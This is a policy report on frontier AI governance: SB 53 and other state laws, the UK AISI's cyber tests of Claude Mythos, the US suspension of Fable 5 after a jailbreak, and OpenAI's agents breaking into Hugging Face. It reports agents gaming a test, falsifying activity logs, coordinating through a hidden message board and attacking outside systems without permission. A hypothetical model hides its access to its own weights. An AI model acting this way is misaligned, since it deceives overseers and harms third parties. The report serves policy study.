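The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a research institute) and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any bill. It argues that evidence-based policy should draw on simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as on harms that have already occurred.

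They call their approach "trust but verify". The state relies on companies' expertise to manage the risks but creates ways to check their claims. Companies publish their safety practices and report incidents, outside researchers test models with legal protection, and employees can report dangers without losing their jobs.

The working group drew partly on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which hid what they knew about the harm their products caused. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a government should use an industry's knowledge but verify its safety claims independently. They also conclude from the internet's history that early design choices can shape a technology for decades. For example, engineers built little security into the early internet and have been adding it ever since.

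The tobacco comparison supports disclosure, but it doesn't show that frontier models are as dangerous as cigarettes. Disclosure could reveal a danger that a tobacco company had hidden, but AI developers may not know what their own models can do, and their files may contain no evidence of an ability nobody has tested. Disclosure rules for AI therefore depend heavily on good testing.

### What SB 53 requires

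Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047. The law doesn't require a kill switch or audits.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

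The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
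- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. It also excludes Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, which do not arise from a single incident.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside assessors and protects its models' weights. The law doesn't specify what level of danger is too high. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside assessors were involved.

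SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. China's filing system exempts internal use, so California officials learn about a danger that Chinese officials could miss, though only through the company's own summary.

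The law forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

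SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that a company has broken SB 53, but has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

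Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

Lawmakers weakened several parts of the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. A July 2025 version would have required annual audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

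### An incident from discovery to the state

In a hypothetical case, a company with $2 billion in revenue uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its software. On 2 March an engineer discovers that the model, while nobody was testing it, gave itself access to its own weights and altered the monitoring records to hide this.

The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident", of which SB 53 recognises four kinds. Three are death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. None of these applies, because nobody has been hurt. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

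If the company decides that the incident meets this description, it must report it by 17 March. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both the company and the public can use. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the company learns on 5 March that the model has also gained control of hospital equipment and could kill a patient, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

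Cal OES has to review the report and may pass it to the governor, the Legislature, federal officials or other state agencies. The law does not let Cal OES order the company to shut the model down. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the version sent to lawmakers may omit what the company calls trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary that does not name the companies.

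The weak point is that the company itself first decides whether the incident must be reported. If its lawyers conclude that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, they will not file a report. The state would then probably hear of the incident only from a whistleblower.

### The first year

The biggest developers had already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so their existence is weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law did turn these voluntary documents into commitments that the attorney general can enforce. But at a state hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

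Cal OES has not yet published a count of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. A Cal OES official said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED, this was because nobody had been injured and the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind.

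The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Investigators from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. If that was deception against OpenAI, the main question is whether it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. The investigators' report came out after the hearing, so the official may not have known about the logs.

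Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt. California could close much of this gap by making companies report any unauthorised access their models gain to another organisation's systems. Officials could then learn from smaller incidents before one killed people.

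Wiener and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had both supported SB 1047. Wiener believes it would have covered the attack, and Calvin says it could have led to compulsory audits and stronger precautions. An annual audit might have found weak controls at OpenAI, but it could easily have missed the unknown software flaw that the agents used to reach the internet. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

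OpenAI changed its position after the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 and go beyond reporting. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the attack, but he does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 so far.

In November the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementing the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026) identifies three areas for further work. California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate models, and it must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research and development. SB 53 has no separate category for such automation, although a developer might mention it in a summary of internal risks.

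The guide calls SB 53 a "critical first step", but people with ties to the law helped write the guide. Singer was a lead writer of the California report that inspired the law. Cuéllar contributed to both the report and the guide and has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works for Cal OES. The guide's criticisms are more persuasive than its praise, because these contributors had little reason to exaggerate the law's gaps.

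### What New York and Illinois added

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) differed considerably from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment aligned the two laws within months. Both now use the same compute and revenue thresholds, as does Illinois's SB 315.

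| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The shorter deadlines are an improvement. A company may not understand an incident after three days, but officials can respond to a rough early warning and wait for the details. California already lets companies amend their reports. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the 72 hours in Illinois begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company doesn't have to finish its investigation first.

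New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the Legislature has to make the changes. New York should therefore be able to respond more quickly when a definition turns out to be wrong.

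Illinois's House passed SB 315 unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it. Under the bill, independent auditors will check each year whether large developers have complied with their own safety frameworks. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full report, while the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

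In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. As CBS describes them, the laws set standards for audits but, unlike the Illinois law, do not require them annually. They could help Illinois by giving auditors time to develop their methods before 2028.

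### Whether companies can set and check their own standards

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This support suggests that disclosure appeals even to people who favour light regulation and would oppose licensing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that SB 53 gives the state the information it needs while leaving companies room to experiment.

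Critics reply that the companies decide what counts as safe, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice. The companies can also lower their standards. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. SB 53 would require a company to explain such a change publicly, but not to reverse it.

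Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, criticises SB 53's lack of verification in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It points out that California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. This is a serious weakness in a policy called "trust but verify", which in its first year relied much more on trust than on verification.

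The audits in Illinois will help verify that companies follow their own frameworks, but they won't make weak frameworks stricter. Suppose a company's framework requires a biology test before every release. An auditor can check the records to find out whether the company skipped one. But if the framework doesn't say which results would rule out a release, the auditor cannot fault the company for releasing the model, whatever the test found.

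The auditor may also depend on the company for future business and for access to its systems. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited an investigation by METR and Redwood Research to events over 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The two organizations also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. This was a voluntary investigation, not a legal audit, but auditors whom a company chooses and pays could face pressure to accept similar limits.

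Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which developers would choose accredited verifiers for routine checks but also undergo audits assigned by the government. The government could order an examination when it had cause for concern, and developers' safety frameworks would have to meet federal standards. This would address both weak standards and auditors' dependence on the companies they audit, but it would require public money and officials who can judge the auditors' work. Until a government can provide both, Illinois could at least require companies to change auditors regularly and publish any limits they placed on an audit.

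### Conflicts between states and attempts to override them

Thierer objects in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that one or two large states should not set AI policy for the whole country. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue on constitutional grounds against bills proposed in California and New York. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits, and Perault and Ramaswamy believe some AI bills impose such a burden. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

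Their argument seems weaker against SB 53 than against a licensing law. Large developers already write safety frameworks, and publishing one costs little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The three laws are also compatible in most respects. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's deadline too. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, examined state AI laws passed between 2023 and 2025 and found a growing consensus, whereas critics had seen a patchwork of contradictory rules.

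The states have also prepared for federal rules. All three laws let companies meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California, this option applies to incident reports. A company that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. These provisions reduce duplicate paperwork, but they do not resolve Thierer's complaint about who should make national policy.

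Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026), an interview with a privacy lawyer, says the order creates obstacles for states that pass certain AI laws and reduces their access to funding. The order cannot repeal those laws, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

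Some people who worked for the administration now agree with part of this criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that colleagues had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk, and called this "a mistake". Ball has since joined OpenAI.

OpenAI wants Congress to write the main parts of the state laws into federal law and then prevent states from regulating the same matters. The company calls this "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Developers would have a single set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain formal protection. But if Congress copied SB 53's definition of an incident, the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed would become national, and no state could fix it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*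 argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong law.

Congress could set national minimum standards now and postpone the decision on overriding stricter state laws. This order makes sense while the evidence is incomplete. Illinois will not begin its audits until 2028, and a federal law that blocked them before then would remove the best chance of learning whether they work. By late November 2026, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, no federal proposal for mandatory rules had become law.

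## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: government tests in Britain, a suspension in the United States

California relies mainly on developers to test their own models and disclose the results. The British government runs its own tests through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In April and May 2026 AISI measured how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack computer networks. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

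### How Britain tested Mythos Preview

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, often before release. AISI can publish its results and advise ministers or companies, but it cannot order a company to delay or withdraw a model. A developer that dislikes the results could refuse access next time.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Under an initiative called Project Glasswing, the company limited access to a group of organisations that would use the model to defend computer systems (Airbus Protect, 2026). Anthropic made that decision itself, and British officials could not have imposed it.

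The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

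Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems around the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about 26%. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence of progress because, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, no other model had passed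 that simulation.

### What the tests can establish

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Its three successes in ten attempts matter because an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might do better.

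A real company might notice the first failed attempt, but AISI's simulations had no defenders. They also lacked common security software and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, and it plans to build simulations with monitoring and real-time responses. In July 2026 it also ran tests with live internet access, which are closer to actual use but mean that a model that exceeds its instructions can reach real systems.

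A test of network attacks also leaves out most other uses of a model, such as help with biological weapons, and does not measure whether an agent would attack a network without being told to. A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. High scores are better evidence of a model's ability than low ones, because a model is very unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by accident but can fail for many reasons besides a lack of ability.

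AISI used the April results to urge organisations to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep detailed logs. Like other measures that build resilience, these precautions were worthwhile even if AISI had overestimated the model. But if Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, AISI could have repeated its advice but not blocked the sale.

### The order of 12 June

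On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers, and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Anthropic also set them to block many requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past it should still be far from anything dangerous.

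Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, except lawful permanent residents of the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

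Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had sent them to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025 over exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

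Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns products that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. The other lets the government impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for an order against all foreign nationals, because the order required a nurse in Canada to have the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order had no end date and would last until BIS sent another letter to change or cancel it.

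### What the government said and what others reported

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger but did not explain why these two models created it.

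S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart within the Commerce Department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government does not appear to have published CAISI's assessment.

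Most of what the public knows about the immediate cause comes from other people. David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. News organisations identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claim that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness".

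Anthropic confirmed that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, but disputed the seriousness of the findings. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the demonstration code.

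If that is right, the suspension kept very little from foreign intelligence agencies. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though it is unclear how many had seen the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account would be much better evidence, because it would show what the researchers tested and what they thought of the jailbreak.

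### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export rules also cover some disclosures inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled design files to a Brazilian colleague there, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to Brazil. The rules would fit a model's weights fairly well, since anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But people who use Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights.

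The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a model's answer "releases" the technology behind it. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

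Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible. He thinks it could cover the weights and arguably some dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but he is much less sure that it covers ordinary remote use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority. The order ended a week later, so the court may never rule on the case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if BIS can regulate remote access under current law, it could also control a wide range of other activity involving foreigners.

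### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners". *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes him as saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the permission covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This made some sense, because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not Fable 5's users.

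The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised officials more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

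OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process. In late June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and postponed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA. OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, 2026).

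Such cooperation was officially voluntary. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence, although it had given officials a preview of its model before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI therefore had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

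### What the suspension achieved and cost

The order's main advantage was speed. It took both models offline within hours, which would have been impossible with open-weight models. The order was also reversible.

The suspension had some option value because it could be reversed, and Anthropic and the government used the time to examine Amazon's findings and improve the classifier. Whether 18 days offline were justified depends on which account of the jailbreak is correct. If it gave attackers a serious new capability, the delay did little harm by comparison. If older models could do the same things, the government could have asked for the new classifier while Fable 5 stayed online. That alternative would be less realistic if, as Sacks claims, Anthropic refused to make a fix, but the government has not released a record of the discussions.

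Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the harm the shutdown caused. NDTV Profit calls it commercially costly and reports that critics argue it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The partners that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access for at least two weeks. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to gain access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This could make allies reluctant to depend on an American model for their security. The order also initially cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been able to help fix the problem.

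The government's earlier conflict with Anthropic made its motives for the June order harder to judge. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump said a week after the order that he did not see the company as a security threat. None of this proves that officials acted in bad faith, but without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified precaution or a punishment.

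### Regulation by the president

In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe how presidents increasingly regulate the economy themselves, without explicit direction from Congress. Presidents rely on their constitutional authority or on broad powers in old statutes, often those for emergencies and national security. Courts examine such measures less closely than ordinary agency rules, and presidents can skip the public consultation that agencies must usually hold. Meyer and Sitaraman find such regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation. Their examples come from presidents of both parties and include the AI rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

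*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies the idea to the measures against Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which ended through informal negotiations. Legally, the idea fits only loosely, because Lutnick's letter came from a department using export-control powers granted by Congress. In practice, the order had all three faults that Meyer and Sitaraman identify. Officials sent it privately, did not publish their evidence, and changed their position twice in 18 days.

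A president who regulates this way can also choose which outsiders to consult, a point in Meyer and Sitaraman's article that a Jotwell review emphasises. In June, officials apparently acted on information from a single company with large financial ties to Anthropic. Other developers could not tell from the order what they had to do. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a system of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. Some AI executives who had backed deregulation soon wanted formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

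Supporters of executive action can reply that Congress is slow and that a dangerous vulnerability cannot wait for months of consultation. This is a good argument for an emergency power, but not for letting officials keep their reasons secret after the emergency has passed.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published a column on the case by a former under secretary of commerce for export administration. The column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, treats the case as an example of a fundamental dilemma in export policy and calls the problems it raises "intractable". Banning all foreigners from using an AI model also cuts off allies, customers and the developer's own foreign staff, while a foreign agent can evade a narrower ban by using an American's account.

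### What a published trigger and a right of review would have changed

Suppose the Commerce Department had announced in advance that it would suspend a model if a jailbreak let people do much more harm than they could with tools already available. Before the government acted, CAISI could then have tried Amazon's prompts on other models, as Anthropic did afterwards. Officials would have had a strong case for the order if Fable 5 had proved much more dangerous than the others, and no grounds for it otherwise. The same test would have applied to OpenAI's models.

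Anthropic is now drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are a sensible basis for triggering a suspension, but the government should decide which scores are high enough, because the companies have an interest in a high threshold.

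A right of review would still have let the Commerce Department act on the Friday evening. The department would then have had to show its evidence in confidence to Anthropic and an independent panel, and the order would have lapsed after, say, a week unless the panel confirmed it. Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT needed similar confirmation. The panel could also have asked about less drastic measures. For example, Anthropic might have sent all cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 while it improved the classifier, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else.

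Officials would still need some power to act on dangers the published trigger does not cover. Publishing too much detail could help attackers, but the government can disclose its criteria without revealing how a particular jailbreak works. A panel would need technical experts independent of the company and its competitors.

Such a system had support even before the suspension ended. Days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. On 18 June members of the House asked the Commerce Department how it evaluated models and what guidance developers could rely on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more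 rules on the release of frontier models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

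## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and the government response

The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 because it feared that people would misuse the model. Less than two weeks after the suspension ended, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. Until then, officials had relied mainly on laboratory experiments for evidence that agents might escape their developers' control.

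### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. As in some of AISI's tests, an agent must break into software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and stop them from contacting one another.

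OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness they specified. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one found a way to leave messages that other agents could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used this message board. Those 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

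The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already found a way to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they got the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

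One agent left after describing the attack in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another recognised that it had no permission and paused, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier, as the chronology in OpenAI's technical report makes clear.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
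| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advises that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the affected system offline; cyber tests resume two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
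| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity eight days after the intrusion began and more than seven weeks after its own staff had seen the first signs. Hugging Face detected the attack first and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

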